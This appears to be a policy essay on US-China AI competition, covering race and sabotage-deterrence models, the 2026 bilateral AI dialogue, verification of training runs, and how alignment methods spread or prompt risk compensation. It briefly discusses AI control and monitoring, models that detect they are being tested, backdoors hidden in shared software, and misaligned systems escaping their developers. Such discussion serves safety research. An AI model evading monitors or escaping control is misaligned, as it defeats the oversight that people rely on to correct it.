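In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant rate *g*, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and usually more likely the further above it the firm goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

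A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α − β*. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, profits grow at *g*(*α − β*) and nobody runs any risk. With a constant rate of disaster *λ* above the threshold, both firms do better by pacing when

*λ > (1 − g)(α − β)*

Suppose racing raises profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half of full speed. Slowing development to match safety gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile for both sides if the yearly risk of disaster is above about 5 per cent.

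The firms' behaviour depends on two cutoffs in the level of risk. Below the lower cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans that neither firm would want to change. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is the only equilibrium. Between the two, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Diplomacy could be especially useful in this middle range, because it might move two rivals from racing to pacing without changing what either of them wants. Faster safety progress and more patience also favour pacing.

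In this model, a follower with a short lag does surprisingly little harm. Risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the safety threshold, so the follower can race to catch up while the leader waits, and then both can advance at the rate safety improves. But the model assumes the same threshold for both firms. If the follower is more careless, or publishes weights that criminals can use, its catching up is itself dangerous.

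Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before release. Pacing is harder to sustain in this case, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two firms in the model maximise profit and care about a disaster only because it would end their income. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments presumably care more about their citizens' survival than firms do, which would favour pacing, but they may also be more afraid of coming second.

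*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI. The winner gets almost everything and the loser almost nothing, but a catastrophe would hit both equally, whoever caused it.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and deployment by either of two rivals carries an expected loss from catastrophe of 300 for each. A state that deploys first expects 100 − 300, or −200. A state that waits while its rival deploys expects −300. Deploying is better by 100, and would be even if the expected loss were 3,000, because the loss is the same in both cases. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, which is worth 0 to each.

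Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value and players still go ahead with them. Smaller disasters don't deter players either, since the prize for winning is just as large. Tan proposes making an unsafe deployer liable for both players' losses, or making the winner share the prize. No court could impose that liability on China or the United States, so sharing looks more realistic between states, if the loser can trust the winner to keep the promise.

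The cancellation depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the other state does. If waiting makes the rival wait too, the choice is between −200 for deploying and 0 for waiting, and a larger potential catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation in a model of the period before a race begins, provided that the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is therefore mainly about whether rivals can still see and respond to each other's restraint, and whether the race has a finish line after which responding is useless.

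A short lag also makes it less plausible that second place is worth nothing, as Tan assumes. Z.ai's market value rose to about $65 billion while its models trailed the frontier, and many governments would be content with a model four months behind the best. If first place is worth 100 and second place is worth 70, deploying first gains only 30, which an agreement could more easily outweigh. Tan's assumption seems more plausible if AI starts improving itself quickly.

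### How much of the speed comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the excess speed. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

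Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent. The extra time helps because safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later stage less dangerous.

Gan compares two reasons why catastrophe risk is higher when labs race than when they follow the common rule. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Removing the competition for the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, that competition explains 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent.

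The contest may look important partly because of how Gan fitted the model. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to whatever would make them do so. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest would make the labs behave as Gan assumed. So the result is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

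In this model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, and total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated. A Chinese lab that catches up therefore adds its own danger and also speeds up the others. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

If all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. Chinese open-weight releases fall short of this because they come out after the work is finished, and the weights reveal little about the data and failed experiments behind them. Gan also notes that American labs' published findings would reach foreign rivals.

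### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also stop a rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and bomb it as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

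Hendrycks and colleagues think this already roughly describes the situation, because AI projects are easy to damage and rivals have strong reasons to do so. To make it more stable, they want states to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that a harmless project doesn't provoke an attack.

Deterrence of this kind requires a state to notice a rival's bid for superintelligence in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that outsiders may miss a breakthrough or see one that isn't there. A training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for a better coding assistant, whereas a warhead on a missile is fairly easy to identify. If progress comes in many small steps, rivals may not think any single step justifies a war.

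Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI research also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state that sabotages research attacks first, and the victim may hit back. Sabotage might also achieve little, because engineers can restore a training run from a backup, and a state that expects attacks will spread its computers over more sites or bury them.

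Parity makes the threat of sabotage more believable, since both sides have AI systems that are good at hacking. But it also gives a follower less reason to carry the threat out. Few governments would risk a war to keep a rival from getting something they will have themselves in five months, unless they think those five months will be decisive. The leader could also sabotage a follower's project that is only months behind its own, and each side might then spend its time disabling the other's work.

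### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, agreed to make the dialogue a formal process with an emergency line. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted common ground on runaway agents and non-state actors. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack, and added that labs can slow down whenever they like. Judging by the race models, the labs could do so together, but any one of them would find it much harder to slow down alone.

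President Trump and President Xi confirmed the plan at the White House later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, under which they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again, and set up a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government kept "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

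An incident channel could prevent a war without slowing anyone's AI development. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have seen a sophisticated attack from American computers. An early call might have persuaded them that the American government hadn't ordered it. But the two sides left the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

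The Chinese side seems to have seen the same gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short in September and that specific questions would wait until November. The post suggests agreeing first on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens to a side that doesn't. It also calls for involving more countries.

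On 10 November, Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue would advance at the Shenzhen summit the following week and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether they did. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

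The summit did produce an understanding on military AI. According to Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), no major military operation should begin without human involvement. President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend the principle to other major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. A person who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but can't do much to catch a mistake.

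Trump has been unwilling to go much further. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Three days before the leaders met, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent called the American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

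Xi's position is easier to take for a country whose labs are behind, because a general agreement to slow down would set the leader back more than the follower. A Chinese call for cooperation also doesn't show whether Beijing would accept limits on DeepSeek or Moonshot. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Slowing down in one country

The White House has had more success with American companies. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties, no limit on speed and no Chinese signatories.

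Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it wouldn't slow the labs down, because each would gain as much from speeding up as before. The accord's audits could still make development safer at the same speed. In the model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, five times the assumed starting level, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 53.6 per cent. A common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 per cent.

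Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that month and proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead.

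Amodei had earlier argued, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), for keeping advanced chips out of China so that the United States and its allies could stay in front. A lead does give a country some room to slow down. If a follower is *L* months behind and keeps going at full speed, while the leaders slow to a fraction *v* of that speed, the follower draws level after

*L / (1 − v)* months

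If Chinese labs are 4 to 8 months behind, American labs could stop for that long, or go at half speed for 8 to 16 months, before losing first place. They might have somewhat longer if Chinese labs depend on distilling American models.

Labs that obeyed the common rule in Gan's model would need much more time than that, 69 months. A Chinese lab that started 8 months behind and progressed at the racing labs' speed would finish after 26 months. The Chinese lab would probably take longer because China has far less computing power, but a pause long enough to make a large difference would almost certainly need China's agreement.

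An agreement among American companies is still useful before then. It could keep them from racing one another, which is a separate problem from racing China, and a few more months of safety work may be worth a lot just before a dangerous step. It would also give American negotiators something to offer, since Beijing has little reason to accept a limit that the leading companies haven't accepted themselves.

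### Which dangers rivals both want to reduce

Two rivals can agree more easily when a danger would hurt both of them and neither gains much from creating it. Terrorists' use of pathogens fits this description well, as does an AI system escaping its developer's control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, finds the same four worries in many countries' policies: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that operators can't control.

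The list slightly overstates how much the two governments agree. Both worry about cyberattacks and manipulation, but both also have agencies that carry out cyberattacks and try to influence people abroad. The governments may agree to keep such tools from criminals without giving them up themselves. Bessent's plan in May was a protocol of this kind, to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

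Open weights complicate even an agreement to keep dangerous AI tools from criminals. American officials may see a Chinese lab's published model as the main way criminals get these tools, while China gains influence and customers by publishing it. But criminals could also use the model against Chinese banks and power companies, which gives Beijing its own reason to hold back the most dangerous models.

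Agreements also differ in how much checking they require.

| What the states agree to do | What each would need to check |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Whether the other side has hidden one |
| Test models before release | Test records, and the model itself once it is public |
| Keep people in military decisions | Software and procedures inside command systems |
| Limit the pace of development | Where large groups of AI chips are, and what they are running |

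States can try agreements on reporting without much trust, because a false promise to report does limited damage. They need more trust to agree on the pace of development, since a state that keeps its promise to slow down could become less secure if its rival does not. Military command software is probably the hardest to check, because an army can show inspectors a system that waits for human approval and install a different version the next day.

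*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might check large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough records to show which training run had produced each snapshot, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to confirm it. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so nobody could collect a large number in secret. A cheating state would then have to hide the chips, falsify the records, or train with less computing power.

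Training with less computing power is the most worrying of these. GCSP suggests an international threshold of around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, combined with a capability test and regular reviews. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took only about 10²⁵ operations, so a rule based on computing power alone would not have covered it. Inspectors would need to monitor progressively smaller training runs each year, as well as the later stages of training, which produced GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability.

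Inspection must also be fast. If the lead is only six months and a state can cheat for six months before anyone notices, the honest side finds out too late. Fudenberg and Koh identify this danger in hidden capabilities. States that can watch each other continuously can slow down together and speed up again if one of them cheats. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous seems to conflict with this, but in their model the teams choose a safety level once and can never respond.

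Inspectors would most need to enter the data centers that each government most wants to protect. An inspector who can confirm what a cluster is training might also learn how to copy it or where to attack it. China's open releases make part of the inspectors' work easier, because American testers can already download the finished models without permission. But they learn nothing this way about the next model, which matters most to an agreement to limit the pace of development. Chinese testers can't download the leading American models.

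## Whether alignment research pays off without control over adoption

Without an agreement that inspectors can check, an American lab that finds a better alignment method can't make DeepSeek or Mistral use it. The method's value then depends largely on which labs choose to adopt it.

Suppose a leading lab has a 2 per cent chance of building a dangerously misaligned system, and each of the four labs behind it has a 10 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one lab builds such a system is 35.7 per cent. The leader then finds a method that halves the risk at any lab that uses it.

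| Labs using the method | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least one failure that nobody contains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 5.5% |
| The leader | 35.0% | 4.7% |
| The leader and one follower | 31.4% | 4.2% |
| All five | 19.4% | 2.8% |

If only the leader uses the method, the world gets about 4 per cent of the benefit that universal adoption would bring. But the middle column treats every failure as equally dangerous, even though some AI systems are more powerful than others. The last column assumes, as before, that other labs fail to contain the leader's system 80 per cent of the time and a follower's 10 per cent. Under that assumption, the leader's use of the method alone brings more than a quarter of the benefit of universal adoption. As following labs approach the frontier, their failures get harder to contain, so it matters more whether they adopt the method too.

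The example also assumes that the method works equally well on every lab's models, costs nothing, and doesn't lead anyone to take more risk. If all five labs relied on the same method, their failures would no longer be independent.

### How a method reaches a lab that nobody can compel

A rival will most readily adopt an alignment method that improves its own product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread this way. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as safety research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Chatbot developers in every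 country then had a commercial reason to copy the method.

A Chinese lab's use of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed from RLHF, is better documented. In this method, an AI model replaces the human raters and ranks answers using a written set of principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models trained this way are less harmful than models trained with RLHF alone and do better on some reasoning tasks. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek describes using the approach for questions whose answers no program can check, with the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek credits it with "notable alignment effects" and much better results on subjective evaluations.

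DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used a safety method that an American competitor had published, and was pleased with the result. But each lab writes its own principles, so DeepSeek didn't have to care about the same harms as Anthropic. R1-0528, which did so badly in the American jailbreak test, was built on V3. A lab can evidently use the method to improve its model's answers while making little effort to prevent misuse.

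Publication also spreads safety tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, uses some of the same evaluation methods as British and American testers. Chinese companies also knew about tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically. Publishing a test helps people who already want to run it, and in 2025 the laboratory was more interested in doing so than the companies were.

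A lab can also adopt an alignment method because it is built into something the lab installs for another reason. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that Chinese and American developers adopted each other's open models at similar rates just after release. Testing software is also easy to share. An international network of government AI safety institutes used Britain's Inspect and a Singaporean platform for a joint pilot test. This case documents shared safety code, but it involved governments testing models, and testing can only identify a lab's problems, not fix them.

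Distillation could go further, because a lab that trains its model on a leader's outputs might copy the leader's caution without noticing. Tang and Yen's student models picked up caution from their teacher in this way. Much of the effect came from about 2 per cent of the positions in the teachers' answers, where the cautious and reckless teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removed 59 per cent of the difference between the two Granite students, and 29 per cent for a Qwen student. One drawback was that the cautious teacher's students also became less willing to take the useful option when only property was at stake.

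Refusals don't seem to transfer as well. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of student models more useful but more likely to answer harmful requests. Anthropic, which wants to stop rivals copying its models, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. There is no documented case of a commercial lab's model becoming better aligned because the lab distilled a rival's model.

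Customers can also demand safety, though mostly the kind that protects them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found no documented safety framework for ten of them. Only five lacked documented compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover information security and that business customers often ask suppliers to meet. Of the five agents from Chinese companies, only one had documented compliance, though the others may comply without publicising it.

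These standards barely cover whether a model has unintended aims. Customers and European regulators may have influenced Z.ai's work against hijacking and DeepSeek's risk policy, but neither company has confirmed this. There is also no clear case of customers making a lab adopt a method against misalignment. Chinese models are largely absent from some formal commercial settings in the United States, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. A lab that expects to be shut out anyway has less reason to meet American buyers' demands.

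Finally, a lab's own government can require a method. China's standards committee came close to this by setting its 95 per cent refusal target for chatbots, although many of the test questions concerned politics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes extending China's existing AI rules to require tests for dangerous capabilities, with stronger protections for riskier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such measures are still voluntary in most countries, though a few are beginning to write them into law. No government is known to require a particular method for preventing hidden or unintended aims in AI models.

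### What a safety method costs

If nobody can compel a lab to use an alignment method, the lab will weigh the method's benefits against the performance, money or time it would give up. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that requires little sacrifice. Developers add synthetic documents to their existing training data, which requires no new algorithm and has only a small effect on general ability. The paper argues that labs are more likely to adopt methods like this, which fit easily into existing training and don't make the model worse.

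Other proposals would cost much more. One is Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Another is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people and copies of a model work together on problems too hard for either alone, and developers train the next model to match the result. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how several alignment methods might fail and finds that these two have the fewest weaknesses. But the paper predicts that private labs will avoid them for fear of falling behind. The cheaper methods tend to share weaknesses, so five labs could each adopt one and all fail for the same reason. The comparison is theoretical, and the costly methods might have other problems.

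Cheaper safety methods help most when a developer cares about safety but has a competitor close behind. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes such a developer as spending a limited safety budget on whatever reduces risk most for the price. A cheaper method lets it reduce risk further on the same budget. A developer that acts only because regulators, employees or the public are complaining will choose whatever satisfies them. It may prefer an expensive audit that everyone can see to a cheap training method that outsiders can't check.

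Researchers who want a reluctant lab to use their work should therefore think about how an outsider could tell whether the lab had used it. Redwood thinks this favours AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model so that it can do little damage even if it is misaligned. Redwood does control research itself, but its reasoning seems sound, because an evaluator can more easily test whether a monitor catches bad behaviour than whether a model has good aims.

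The drawback of working on methods that labs will readily adopt is that the labs might have developed them anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies fund safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If an outsider does the same work for free, the company can put the money it saves into capabilities. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) similarly advises governments and charities to favour work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product, because companies already pay for product improvements.

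This advice is in tension with the evidence on adoption, since RLHF spread because it improved the product. The best opportunities for outside researchers are probably methods that no company would profit much from developing but any company could use cheaply. One example is the biology data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### How much of a national lead safety uses up

American officials sometimes object to safety requirements because they might help China catch up. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that the effect would be tiny. He estimates that a large lab could do the dangerous-capability tests in proposed American laws for about $25 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of what it might spend on training its next major model. People at AI companies thought the cost would be closer to 1 per cent,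 including staff time, complexity and delay. Alexander allows another 1 per cent for later rules. If the United States started with ten times China's computing power, the combined 2 per cent would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

Chip sales matter far more on these figures. Alexander cites projections that the United States would add 10 to 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on smuggling, but only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips. Some safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. Better security would make it harder for spies to steal model weights, and devices that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder. American caution might also help Chinese officials who want more caution.

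This argument is a good answer to people who oppose modest testing rules because of China. It is much less relevant to alignment methods that weaken a model or take months to apply. When the lead is 4 to 8 months, a method that delays release by one month uses up an eighth to a quarter of it. Alexander thought the American computing advantage was worth one to two years, well above the lead that testers have measured since.

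### Cheaper computing and the less careful developer

A government could try to pay part of the safety cost by giving developers cheaper computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study when this would work. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, *Xₚ*, and safety, *Xₛ*:

*p = B · Xₚᵝ* and *s = A · Xₛᵅ · p⁻ᶿ*

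Here *p* is the system's performance, and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly its results grow. The higher *θ* is, the more safety work a more capable system needs to remain equally safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone.

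If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 0.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety raises its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 19 per cent. If *θ* is 2, the same change lowers those odds by about 29 per cent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. With identical developers, cheaper computing therefore makes the world safer when *θ* is below *α/β* and more dangerous when it is above. Alignment research that weakens the link between performance and danger, and so lowers *θ*, could bring it below that threshold.

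A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the world very safe, because nobody else can compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so the winner gains nothing by pushing performance further.

With a smaller subsidy, helping the less careful developer can be better. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which one developer expects twice as large a loss from a disaster as the other does, and a subsidy halves the price of computing for one of them. If the more careful developer gets the subsidy, the other cuts corners to keep up. If the less careful one gets it, the pressure on it eases and it spends more on safety, while the more careful one gives up relatively little safety to compete. Subsidizing the less careful developer was safer at every level of *θ* they tried.

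With other settings and a high enough *θ*, subsidising the careful developer was safer. It was also safer when the developers strongly disagreed about how hard safety was and only the winner's system could cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many cases numerically, so the patterns aren't mathematically proven.

The model is a poor reason to send cheap chips to whichever lab seems most reckless, because nobody has measured the parameter values that determine its result and it leaves out misuse. But it shows a risk in backing a careful national champion. If a government gave Anthropic cheap computing power, for instance, a rival in another country might skip more tests in response.

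### When a safer method leads to more risk

A better alignment method can also change how much risk its users accept. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company but has little effect on the total risk. Every system would be safer at its old level of performance, but each company can now build a more powerful system at the risk it accepted before, and competition pushes it to do so. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, seat belts may make some people drive faster, though usually not fast enough to cancel the whole benefit.

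Compensation stops when a lack of chips, money or know-how keeps a company from pushing performance any further. The company can't trade extra safety for extra performance, so the method reduces the risk. A small improvement in safety may therefore achieve nothing, while one large enough to take companies to that limit works. In the model, safety research can help most at companies that care least about safety, since they were never holding performance back for it. A Chinese lab short of chips may also be near its limit. But the companies that care least are also the least likely to adopt a method that has any drawback for them.

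Guest and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the dangerous valley. Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer, and a disaster would cause losses of 50 for the developer and 950 for everyone else. At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, the developer's expected loss is 15, so it keeps the system in the lab. If an alignment method reduces the risk to 5 per cent, the developer's expected loss falls to 2.5 and it releases the system. The world is then worse off than if the system had stayed in the lab, because the total expected loss is 50 and the benefit is only 10. A method that reduced the risk to 0.5 per cent would reduce the total expected loss to 5, which is less than the benefit of release.

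*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made labs comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous ones. This is hard to test because RLHF also made chatbots popular, and the money from them would have sped up development anyway. Guest and colleagues also worry that alignment work can add more to capabilities than to safeguards.

According to one reply to *Notes on risk compensation*, AI labs probably aren't holding back enough for compensation to matter. If they are going almost as fast as they can, safety work just makes them safer. This seems right for labs such as xAI, which have shown little restraint. It fits less well when a lab withholds a finished model from the public because of its risks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would presumably have released it sooner with better safeguards.

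Governments may compensate as well. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares public concern to a thermostat, where visible failures lead to more safety work, which leads to fewer failures and less concern. It also suggests that preventing minor incidents now could be slightly harmful, because a frightening one might persuade governments to sign a treaty. Relying on such an incident is risky when many labs publish their weights, since nobody could recall the system that caused it. It would also work only if an accident in one country alarmed the others, and a rival might instead see a chance to get ahead.

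### What rivals could research together

Rivals could do some of the research jointly instead of waiting for methods to spread. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four dangers of joint research: it could speed up AI development everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then examines four areas of research for these dangers.

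| Area | Examples | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Revealing details of hardware and security, or a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | Common rules for safety frameworks and incident reports | Standards that favour one country's companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a joint research cluster | Use of the equipment for other purposes, or tampering |
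| Evaluations | Tests of a model's skill at hacking or biology | Revealing defence secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually confirms a claim without improving a model, and protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification tools could contain backdoors, but the cooperating countries could reduce that danger by developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Evaluations can reveal ways to improve a model, because testers try to get its best performance and a trick that does so can also improve a product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tests, and some developers later built the instruction into their models.

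In an encouraging Cold War precedent, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accidental explosion, and the Americans could explain the devices without revealing how their weapons worked. But the devices didn't make the weapons more powerful, whereas RLHF made language models much more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as safety research that also advances capabilities. Methods for training a model to have the right aims aren't one of the four areas. Cooperation in those areas would make promises easier to check, but each lab would still choose its own alignment methods.

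Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American authors of AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The contributors agreed on research priorities such as tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

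An employee's name on a research agenda doesn't commit the company to anything. The list also includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models cause much of the worry about open weights. Still, the meeting gave researchers at rival companies a chance to learn about each other's methods, which is usually how published research begins to influence practice.

Companies in one country can cooperate more closely. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes labs testing each other's models, reporting near-misses, and sharing alignment methods. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and its members share some safety information. Felstead worries that American competition law deters closer cooperation, since an agreement to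 pause development could look like a cartel limiting supply. A legal exemption for safety work would help, but every member of the forum is American, so the exemption would not by itself extend cooperation to labs in rival countries.

A leading state might also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the deal requires that the two sides not be too close in capability, so a follower four months behind may be a poor candidate. The two sides could still share safety methods that help them both without asking for anything in return.

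### When the method helps a hostile owner

An American lab might hesitate to share a good alignment method with a hostile state, because the method would make that state's AI systems more useful to it. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, the principal being whoever the system obeys. A government that wants AI for mass surveillance gets better results, at less risk to itself, from a system that reliably follows orders. Fear that a powerful system might turn on its owner could be the main thing stopping a dictator from putting it in charge of the police, and better alignment would remove that fear.

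RLHF is already public, so any government can use it to make today's models reasonably obedient. The problem is greater for new methods that would let people trust much more capable systems. Those methods would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment, so sharing only the most useful work would not avoid the problem.

Whether to share such a method depends on which outcome is worse and more likely. If a misaligned system in a hostile state could escape and harm everyone, as MIRI expects of any superintelligence, other countries would gain from helping that state prevent it. If defenders could contain a misaligned system, but the state could use an obedient one to dominate its neighbours or its own people, it would be better to keep the method secret. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through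 government safety institutes. They concede that secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes, but still expect well-chosen alignment work to do much more good than harm.

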